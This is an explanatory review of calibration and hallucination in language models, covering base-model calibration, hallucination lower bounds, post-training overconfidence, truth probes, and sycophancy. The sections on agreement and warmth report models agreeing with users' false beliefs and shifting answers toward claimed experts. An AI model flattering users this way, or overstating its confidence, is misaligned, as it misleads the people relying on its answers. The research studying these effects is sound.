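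Together these steps predict that a base model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Architecture plays a part in one step, because it affects which corrections a network can easily learn. The explanation covers only the confidence in the top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect the whole distribution over answers to be calibrated, because the corresponding set of corrections is too large for a network to learn.

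### Direct answers, reasoning and instruction training

They tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples to set the style of the reply, which was a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning.

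| Model and style of reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Base, short answer or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident |
| Instruction-trained, short answer or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-trained, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy, and even models with under a billion weights were well calibrated. A small model that answers few SimpleQA questions correctly can be well calibrated only if its 50 replies vary widely. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the result may not hold for other measures.

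The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately and miscalibrated when they reasoned first, so the subject didn't cause the miscalibration. Before a model has worked through a hard problem, it usually can't predict the number it will arrive at. The underconfidence is less troubling for a user who asks only once and so gets a single run. If 60% of the sampled solutions to a problem agree and their answer is right, 60% is too low a confidence for the majority answer, but it is exactly the share of single runs that were right.

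To separate the effects of imitation and preference training, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models built from the same pretrained network, Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both better calibrated than a third version, which had also undergone direct preference optimization and was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the explanation, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the logarithmic penalty, while preference optimization replaces it with an objective that does not reward accurate probabilities. But the comparison covers only one model family at one size, and the explanation does not imply that preference training must harm calibration, only that good calibration is no longer predicted once the objective changes. In the preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the damage to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, while in the conference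 abstract they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral comparison better supports the preprint's narrower wording.

Agreement was well calibrated in Müller and colleagues' tests, which included instruction-tuned and reasoning models. This also suggests that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can predict its own answers. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, to produce the model's final answers to GSM8K problems straight from the question. For step-by-step replies, the adapter had to give the number the reasoning would have produced, without the reasoning. The worse an adapter matched the model's answers, the worse the model's calibration tended to be. However, there were only 15 combinations of model and reply style, and most of those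 with poor matches and poor calibration used step-by-step replies. The correlation may therefore add little to the finding that reasoning worsens calibration.

The measure itself has a small bias. If a model spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates, the largest group among 50 replies would usually contain two, so its measured confidence would be 4% instead of 0.3%. Calibration also requires that the questions resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, for example.

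Image classifiers also often train on cross-entropy, but some are severely overconfident while others are well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on fresh text and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training while the loss on fresh images gets worse, so rescaling the network's outputs can still lower that loss substantially. If this is right, good calibration depends on both the objective and how developers apply it, and a network can lose calibration without any change to its architecture.

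### From writing statements to judging them

Calibration does not determine how often a base model will state something false. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower limit on that rate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published successor to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extends the result to include prompts and "I don't know" responses.

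Their idea is that a model that writes only valid statements must in some sense be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Suppose there is a finite set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors, and all the training text is valid. Now set up a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without any further training if one counts a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

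error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in the test) − V/E − δ

δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. The proof considers the two ways of failing the test.

1. The model may rate an error as valid. Each such text makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the errors in writing.
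2. The model may rate valid texts as errors. Twice their share of the test equals the share of the training distribution that falls below the threshold.
3. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does, up to δ.
4. The valid texts can take up at most V/E of that probability, because there are only V of them and each has at most 1/E. The rest goes to errors.

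δ should be small after pretraining, for the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration. If we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a number s and rescale, the slope of the cross-entropy at s = 1 has size δ. So if δ isn't zero, some other s gives a lower loss, and any network able to approximate this simple change should end up with a small δ. A small δ is a modest requirement, since it involves a single threshold and even a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

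The proof assumes no particular architecture, so the limit applies to state-space and diffusion models as much as to transformers, provided that the model fits the distribution of its training text.

### Birthdays that appear once

Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, illustrate the theorem. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, no learner can do better than chance at telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such cases will arise using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It relies on the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

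Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. If we remove one birthday statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. The chance is nearly the same for a new birthday statement from the same source, so about 20% of new ones will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model gives dates for those people about as often as the text does, and 364 of every 365 of these guesses are wrong. The error rate is therefore close to 20%.

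The exact bound subtracts some terms for small samples. With N statements, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that memorizes every birthday in the text and guesses evenly on the rest, and prove an upper limit on its error rate. The table assumes a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

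| Birthday statements in the text | Any calibrated model errs on at least | The memorizing model errs on at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The paper's statement that such models "should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts" is therefore a good approximation only when there is a lot of text. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 200,000 statements concern people mentioned once and 800,000 concern 8,000 celebrities with 100 mentions each, then 96% of the people appear only once. The errors need not concern the people mentioned once, since the memorizing model gets all of those right. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many more people are missing from the text.

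The theorem explains why models get some kinds of facts wrong more often than others. Most national capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound requires no errors. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. Dates from obituaries or details from the minutes of town meetings may appear only once, which raises the singleton rate and the bound. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a network can learn from other examples, so a model can write a new sentence without spelling mistakes.

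Cleaning the training text would not remove the problem, since the theorem already assumes the text has no errors. Adding more examples of "I don't know" isn't enough either, because the theorem allows for those too. Such examples probably fall short because people write "I don't know" about gaps in their own knowledge, not the model's. Someone who publishes an obituary knows the date of birth, so the text doesn't show whether the model would know it.

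### How a calibrated model can state falsehoods

A model's probabilities can be sound even when a statement sampled from them is false. A good base model with no information about a stranger's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, which accurately represents its uncertainty. But the reader sees only one sampled date, worded just as it would be if the model had given it a probability of 99%.

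The share of the error that comes from the draw depends on the question. On the river questions, a model that gives "south" a 70% probability draws "south" 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases. It draws "north" the other 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those cases. Overall, it is right 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09).

| Question | Wrong when the program samples | Wrong when it takes the likeliest answer |
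|---|---|---|
| River, 70% against 30% | 42% | 30% |
| Stranger's birthday | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Always choosing the most likely answer helps with questions about rivers but not about birthdays. To avoid giving false birthdays, the model has to decline to answer more often than people do in its training text.

A model that declines in this way can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem. Suppose it answers correctly about everyone whose birthday was in the text and replies "I don't know" about everyone else. It makes no errors. In the example, its δ is 0.2, because it declines in the 20% of cases where the text would have given a date, and this is just enough to reduce the bound to zero. Kalai and colleagues give an even simpler case, a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In OpenAI's summary of the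 work, they call it a common misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Pretraining by itself does little to encourage abstaining.

The published paper concludes that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This is true of calibration as measured by δ, which compares a model's output with its training text, but such a model can still have a low ECE, which compares confidence with accuracy. For example, the program with the database is certain of every answer it gives and always right, so its ECE on those answers is zero, although its output looks nothing like ordinary text. A developer can therefore try to reduce false statements and overconfidence together. The theorem rules out only a model that both reproduces the frequencies of its training text and never errs on facts that the text left out.

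### How far the assumptions hold

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) identify a simpler property behind the result of the original 2023 theorem. They call it innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In their setting, a calibrated model must innovate when many facts are missing from its training data, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, if post-training made a model put all its probability on a single invented birthday, the model would be less calibrated and the birthday would still be false.

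The reasoning assumes, following Kalai and Vempala, that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. Few of them are true, so almost anything new that the model states is false. If one unseen statement in a thousand is true, a model that puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements will on average put 9.99% on false ones. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for much else, because a model can write the correct sum of two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. The framework also doesn't account for meaning. It counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that this and the absence of prompts are simplifications. The main theorem in the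 version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues avoids the assumption about unseen statements. Under that theorem, a model that can learn a pattern does well in the validity test, and the bound is correspondingly low.

One form of the original bound weakens as the training text grows, until it no longer implies any hallucination. This left open the possibility that enough text would remove hallucination. Das and Srivastava also derive bounds that don't weaken in this way, so more text alone doesn't help as long as the model keeps innovating at the same rate, though it could still help by leaving out fewer facts.

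The newer theorem also makes an unrealistic assumption, that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues concede this and expect even higher error rates where the assumption fails, but that isn't guaranteed. If users ask about famous people more often than the text mentions them, a model will get fewer questions about unfamiliar people than the singleton rate suggests and could make fewer errors.

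A different theory, generation in the limit, gives a more favorable answer because it has a weaker requirement. An algorithm receives an endless series of valid sentences from an unknown language and succeeds if it stops making errors after some finite time. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, note that this is possible for every countable collection of languages. The algorithm doesn't have to reproduce how often each sentence occurs, which cross-entropy rewards. Kalai and colleagues cite other results in this line of work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid sentences or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

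Experiments support the direction of the effects in the original theorem better than their size. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), studied how hallucination varies with miscalibration and with the share of facts seen once. The size of each effect changed a lot with the class of model, its capacity and the data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions. Measuring miscalibration in this sense also requires the true distribution behind the text, which nobody can observe for a real model. The minimum error rate may be the same for every architecture, but the results are consistent with architecture affecting how far above that minimum a model ends up.

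Models can make far more errors than the theorem's minimum, as invented references show. Authors publicize their work, so most titles appear many times, on personal pages, in publication lists and in other papers. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet false references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles, less reliable than a database. They give letter counting as a clearer case of a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which reaches the network as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. Plausible causes of the counting errors are the way the model represents text and the lack of written reasoning, rather than missing facts. The cause of false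 references is less certain. Because the theorem sets only a minimum error rate, it is consistent with a high rate on well-documented facts, but it can't be used to tell whether the network, the data or the training is responsible.

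## What does post-training do to confidence?

Concern about post-training and calibration goes back to two charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They plot the probability GPT-4 gave to each option of some MMLU questions against how often those options were right. The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal. Post-training moved them away from it and raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.007 to 0.074. OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

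The same post-training that made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate also made its answers more truthful on TruthfulQA. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the version trained on human preferences did much better. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions.

### Six models before and after

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had gone through the developer's full post-training. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already tracked calibration from pretraining through later training. But earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, so it was unclear whether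 the format or the new weights caused the miscalibration.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave MMLU questions to each base model as plain text, and to its tuned version both as the same plain text and in the chat format. They used the probability of the answer letter as the model's confidence. The table gives the ECE for each of the three setups.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format | Share of wrong answers, chat format |
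|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 27% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 26% |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points, from about 0.06 to 0.19. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.74 points of ECE. The Brier score also got worse in all six pairs, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the worse calibration.

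The last column helps to show how severe the overconfidence is. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 100% would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. Both Gemma models are at or very near that limit, both Qwen models are above four fifths of it, and both Llama models are a little above half. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but values as high as Gemma's are possible only if it covers just the chosen one.)

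The two sizes within a family are about equally overconfident by this standard, but the families differ greatly. All six are transformers and most of the base models have similar scores, so the developers' post-training recipes are the most likely cause of the difference.

### An answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed the model a question with one of its four options and asked how likely the option was to be correct. The option appeared either in the user's turn or in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it. They did this for all four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and the model would not have chosen most of them.

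Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 15.8 points for the probability of "True", 18.1 for a stated percentage, and 26.8 when the model chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the test, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. The pattern also held on school arithmetic, TruthfulQA, and MMLU questions without listed options.

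Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Their total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the options were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduces overconfidence but does not remove it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. In their interpretation, the model treats having produced an answer as a sign that it must have been confident. Another possibility is that the assistant's answers in fine-tuning data are mostly right, so the model learns to treat an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears in the assistant's turn. The experiment does not distinguish between the two. Either way, a user who asks a chatbot how sure it is of its last answer will tend to get a higher number than one who presents the same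 answer as their own.

### How preference training concentrates probability

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace the overconfidence to an effect called preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. After preference training, a model often gives A far more than 70% of the probability that the two share:

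π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)) > P(people prefer A to B)

The formula for direct preference optimization shows how this can happen. For each pair, training minimizes −ln σ(m), where

m = β · [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π₀ is the model before preference training, and β controls how far the new model may drift from it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Alignment Paradox* that the slope of this loss is negative at every finite margin m, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. Each pair has only one verdict, so no opposing votes limit the margin. If the data held the votes of ten judges, seven for A and three for B, the loss would be lowest at m = 0.85, where σ(m) is 0.7.

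Even a perfect fit to the 70% would concentrate the probability on A. If β is 0.1, an m of 0.85 requires the difference in brackets to reach 8.5, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4,800. If the two responses started out equally likely, they would end up at 99.98% and 0.02%. Spread over a 200-token reply, the change would average about 4% per token, too little for a reader to notice, but in a one-letter reply it would all fall on that letter.

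Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit spreads in this way from preference data to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Their evidence is that preference-trained models show this pattern. They did not trace the habit from particular comparisons to particular questions.

In an invented example of how training affects calibration, a base model answers questions with four options each. It gives the options 60%, 20%, 12% and 8% on each harder question, and 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% on each easier one. Its first choices are right 60% and 85% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Training then cubes every probability and rescales the results to sum to 100%, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by three.

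| | Harder questions | Easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share right, before and after | 60% | 85% |
| Confidence before | 60% | 85% |
| Confidence after | 95.5% | 99.9% |

The model picks the same options as before, but with equal numbers of easier and harder questions, its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.25. Its AUROC has not changed, because the easier questions still have the higher confidence. A hospital that has a doctor check every answer with confidence below 95% would have checked all of these answers before the change and none afterwards.

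To test what happens when preference training goes on for too long, Huang and colleagues ran direct preference optimization on a tuned Mistral 7B for ten passes over the data. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The first pass itself had little effect, raising the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% from 1,615 to 1,630. In Qwen3-8B, the margins between preferred and rejected answers did not grow without limit. The objective allows probability to concentrate indefinitely, but how much it does so depends on the model and on when the developer stops training.

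### Whether the damage is permanent

Xiao and colleagues took four poorly calibrated, preference-trained models with about 7 or 8 billion weights and ECEs between 14.2% and 20.1%. They trained each one further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the logarithmic penalty on the right answer. On new questions from the same collections, ECE fell to between 2.4% and 6.5%, while accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. On science questions from a collection outside the training data, ECE fell from 9–13% to 2–7%.

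The retrained models kept most of the gains from preference training. GPT-4 judged their replies better than the original versions' replies in 46% to 62% of comparisons. So good calibration is compatible with replies that judges like, at least in models of this size.

Raising the temperature to a value chosen on separate questions, a much simpler fix, also recovered a good part of the lost calibration, bringing ECE down to between 6% and 11%. Changing the temperature cannot add knowledge or change which option ranks first, so the scores must still have contained much of the information about which answers were doubtful. In the cubing example, a temperature of three would restore the original probabilities exactly.

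The damage to these models' letter probabilities was therefore largely reversible. It is still unclear whether the same is true of free-text answers, a question Xiao and colleagues leave to later work. Post-training does not always cause this damage. Xiao and colleagues left out Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was already decent, which fits the relatively low Llama figures in the comparison of six pairs.

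### Imitation, preferences and checkable rewards

To find which stage of post-training did the harm, we need to compare versions of the model from each stage, not just the base model and the finished product. This is possible with Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1 8B, because its developers released the weights after every stage. Huang and colleagues asked each version 22,267 factual questions and counted the near-certain answers, those whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

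| After this stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Wrong, of near-certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Near-certain errors became almost 14 times as common, the figure Huang and colleagues stress. But near-certain right answers also became almost four times as common, so the share of near-certain answers that were wrong only slightly more than tripled. Imitation raised that share about as much as preference training did, and the last stage raised it less than either. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single row, because a three-token answer that only just meets the 95% threshold has an overall probability of 86%.

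Some of the paper's other figures are less reliable. The base version of Mistral 7B makes 63, 97 and 186 near-certain errors in three different tests, so the headline claim that post-training multiplies such errors by 10 to 35 depends heavily on the set-up. In a second series of models, built on Mistral, replies grew from about 3 tokens to more than 29, which changes the measure itself.

Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the chat format from that of the weights. They attribute most of the overconfidence to the weights, but their numbers do not fit this conclusion well. In Llama 3 8B, near-certain errors rose from 18 in the base model to 108 in the tuned model with plain text and 637 with the chat format. By subtraction, the format accounts for 85% of the increase in this model, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 49% in Mistral 7B. In the six MMLU pairs, it accounted for only about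 17% of the increase in ECE. Free answers may be more sensitive to the format than single letters, and a count of answers above a threshold can jump when confidence moves only slightly. The format has these effects only because post-training taught the model to respond to it, so the format and weight effects both come from post-training.

It is surprising that imitation harms calibration, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, which produces calibrated models. Huang and colleagues suggest that training towards a single target answer penalizes spread-out probabilities, but pretraining also has a single target at each position. A likelier reason is that cross-entropy rewards calibration to the training text. The people or models that wrote the fine-tuning answers mostly knew them, so a network that matches this text will write with more assurance than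 its own knowledge justifies. Nakkiran and colleagues found little harm from imitation in their Mistral comparison, but they measured agreement between samples.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also favours concentrating probability on one answer. On the river questions, a model that said "south" 70% of the time was right in 58% of cases, while one that always said "south" was right in 70%. A reward for right answers would therefore push the probability of "south" towards 100%, although its chance of being right is still 70%. A user who asks once benefits because random sampling causes fewer errors, but the probability no longer shows how doubtful the answer is.

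### Before, during and after reasoning

For models that reason before they answer, it matters when one measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions that reached the right final answer. The second used reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solution and is trained to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

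They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probability concentrates on a few next tokens. Before the model began reasoning, they used this measure to predict which problems it would solve. After it had finished many solutions, they used the measure to select the most confident tenth and took a majority vote among those. The table gives averages over four sets of competition and school problems.

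| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's early confidence predicted success worse than chance. Its AUROC was 0.320, which means the model was usually more confident on the problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. This confidence was measured at the first token of the reply, so it may reflect how fixed the model's opening words have become more than any estimate of difficulty. Two of the four problem sets are also very small, but the AUROC on MATH500, the largest, was even lower, at 0.255.

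Once the solutions were complete, the same model's confidence was the most useful of the three. Keeping only its most confident solutions raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while doing the same for the other two models lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Li and colleagues found that the model's confidence in right and wrong solutions was almost the same at the start and diverged after it settled on an approach. In the distilled model, right solutions had higher confidence early on, but this reversed partway through, and wrong solutions had higher confidence by the end.

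The model trained by imitation did best when the program used confidence to abandon weak solutions early. Cutting the token budget to 30% raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 18.8% to 26.9%. The model trained by reinforcement learning reached 25.1% at half the budget but fell to 22.9% at 30%.

These results concern discrimination, not calibration. All three versions started from the same instruction-tuned model, so the results show how later training changes where confidence is useful, but not how the first rounds of post-training affected it.

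### Agreement and warmth

People who compare two responses don't judge them only on whether they are true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct. Training a language model with such a reward model makes the language model overconfident too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that training on human preferences can also increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

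A model can reasonably move some way towards a user's view, because the user's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model gives Canberra an 80% chance of being Australia's capital and Sydney 20%, and the user says it is Sydney. If users who offer an opinion are right 60% of the time, independently of what the model knows, the odds for Canberra should fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, which is 73%. A model that falls to 50% has given the user's opinion too much weight, and its confidence will be wrong in conversations even if it is well calibrated on questions asked without an opinion.

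Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested the effect of a warm tone directly. They had the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on medical exam questions, trivia, TruthfulQA, and prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

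The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

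Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the increase in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Shorter replies explained little of the effect. The warm models became less truthful but refused harmful requests about as often as before. They also scored about the same as the originals on MMLU and school arithmetic, apart from Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This suggests that the models had not simply lost knowledge, although it is puzzling that they did worse on the medical questions, which also come from exams.

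This experiment measured errors, not confidence, and the model learned warmth by imitation, without preference training. It shows that a change of style is enough to make answers less true. If judges prefer warm replies, preference training would tend to have the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

Models were less confident in answers that appeared in the user's turn, so the ownership bias looks like the opposite of sycophancy. But in the ownership test the user submits an answer and asks for an assessment, while in the warmth test the user expresses a belief, and disagreeing means contradicting someone who has just revealed something about themselves.

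### Confidence in words

If post-training sharpens token probabilities, a percentage written in the reply might be less distorted. Tian and colleagues' 2023 result in favour of stated confidence came from models trained on human feedback. When a model's token probability is 99% for nearly everything, its stated confidence can easily be more accurate. If it writes "80%" and is right 75% of the time, the written figure is much closer to its actual accuracy.

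That finding compares two measures only after post-training, so it doesn't show whether post-training makes stated confidence less calibrated. The six pairs suggest that it does. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each of the four options, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in the chat format. The ECE for the probability of "True" was lower in both cases but also rose, from 0.10 to 0.29. Models that tend to write high numbers do unusually badly on this test, because three of every four options are wrong.

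Stated confidence can also stay fixed while accuracy changes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, in which the reward included a Brier term for stated confidence. Over 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy moved between 0.69 and 0.81. ECE was therefore 0.12 when accuracy was highest and 0.22 when it was lowest. The researchers had tuned the run only lightly, and other methods of training for calibration do better. Distillation can pass the problem on to a student model, which according to *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) normally learns the teacher's stated confidence, typically near 1.

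Agreement between samples held up better in Müller and colleagues' tests, but it misses the errors that post-training has made nearly certain. Huang and colleagues took questions that a tuned Mistral 7B had answered wrongly with near certainty and sampled ten new answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. They found that 68% of the errors persisted. Among near-certain answers, agreement had an AUROC of only 0.535. This is almost unavoidable, because an answer whose tokens all have probabilities near 1 will be the same in nearly every sample.

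The best-documented harm is to token probabilities on short factual answers. In the Tülu models, it begins with imitation training and grows with preference training, the stage where the mechanism is clearest. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks concentrates probability further, but it can make confidence a better guide to which finished solutions are right. For stated confidence, it is still unknown which stage causes the problem, because none of these studies tracked it from one stage to the next. A 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues suggested that models may imitate how people express certainty, in which case the cause would be the text they learn from. Leng and colleagues' result points instead to the reward model.

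## How do models represent truth, ignorance and refusal inside?

A base model and its post-trained version have the same architecture, so any difference in how they process the same text comes from post-training. Researchers can look for such differences in the activations, which are the vectors the network computes for each token at each layer. A simple formula applied to these vectors can detect some properties of the text, such as whether a statement is true.

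### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts some property of the text. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, use one of the simplest kinds. They give a model many statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activation at the last token of the prompt in one chosen layer. The truth direction t is the difference between two averages:

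t = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements)

For a new statement with activation h, the probe computes

p(true) = σ(h · t)

where h · t multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 0.5) for true statements and (−1, −0.5) for false ones. Then t is (2, 1). A new statement with the activation (0.6, −0.2) gets 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the probe labels it true. In a large model such as Llama 3.3 70B, each activation has 8,192 numbers, but the calculation is the same.

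If the probe does well on new statements, the activations contain something that correlates with truth, but it may not be truth itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where ordinary testing can't tell the difference. If every example comes from a model that follows its instructions, then whether an answer is true and which answer the instructions call for can each be worked out from the other, so the probe could be reading either. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the tester needs cases where the two disagree.

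Truth probes can also fail when the wording changes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) recounts that early probes failed on negated versions of their training statements, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists later work that found probes sensitive to paraphrases and typing errors. A probe that labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true may have learned only that the two names are associated.

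In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth work on others. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics each worked well on the other four. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where Llama 3.3 70B answered a science question and then changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so there was a common truth direction that training on one kind of statement had missed.

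Even a probe that detects truth may be detecting something that doesn't affect the output. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs, and seeing whether the output changes. When Ying and colleagues steered along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones. Steering along the common direction made performance slightly worse. The direction that best detects falsehoods in general may therefore play no part in producing true answers.

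### Why predicting text would create a truth direction

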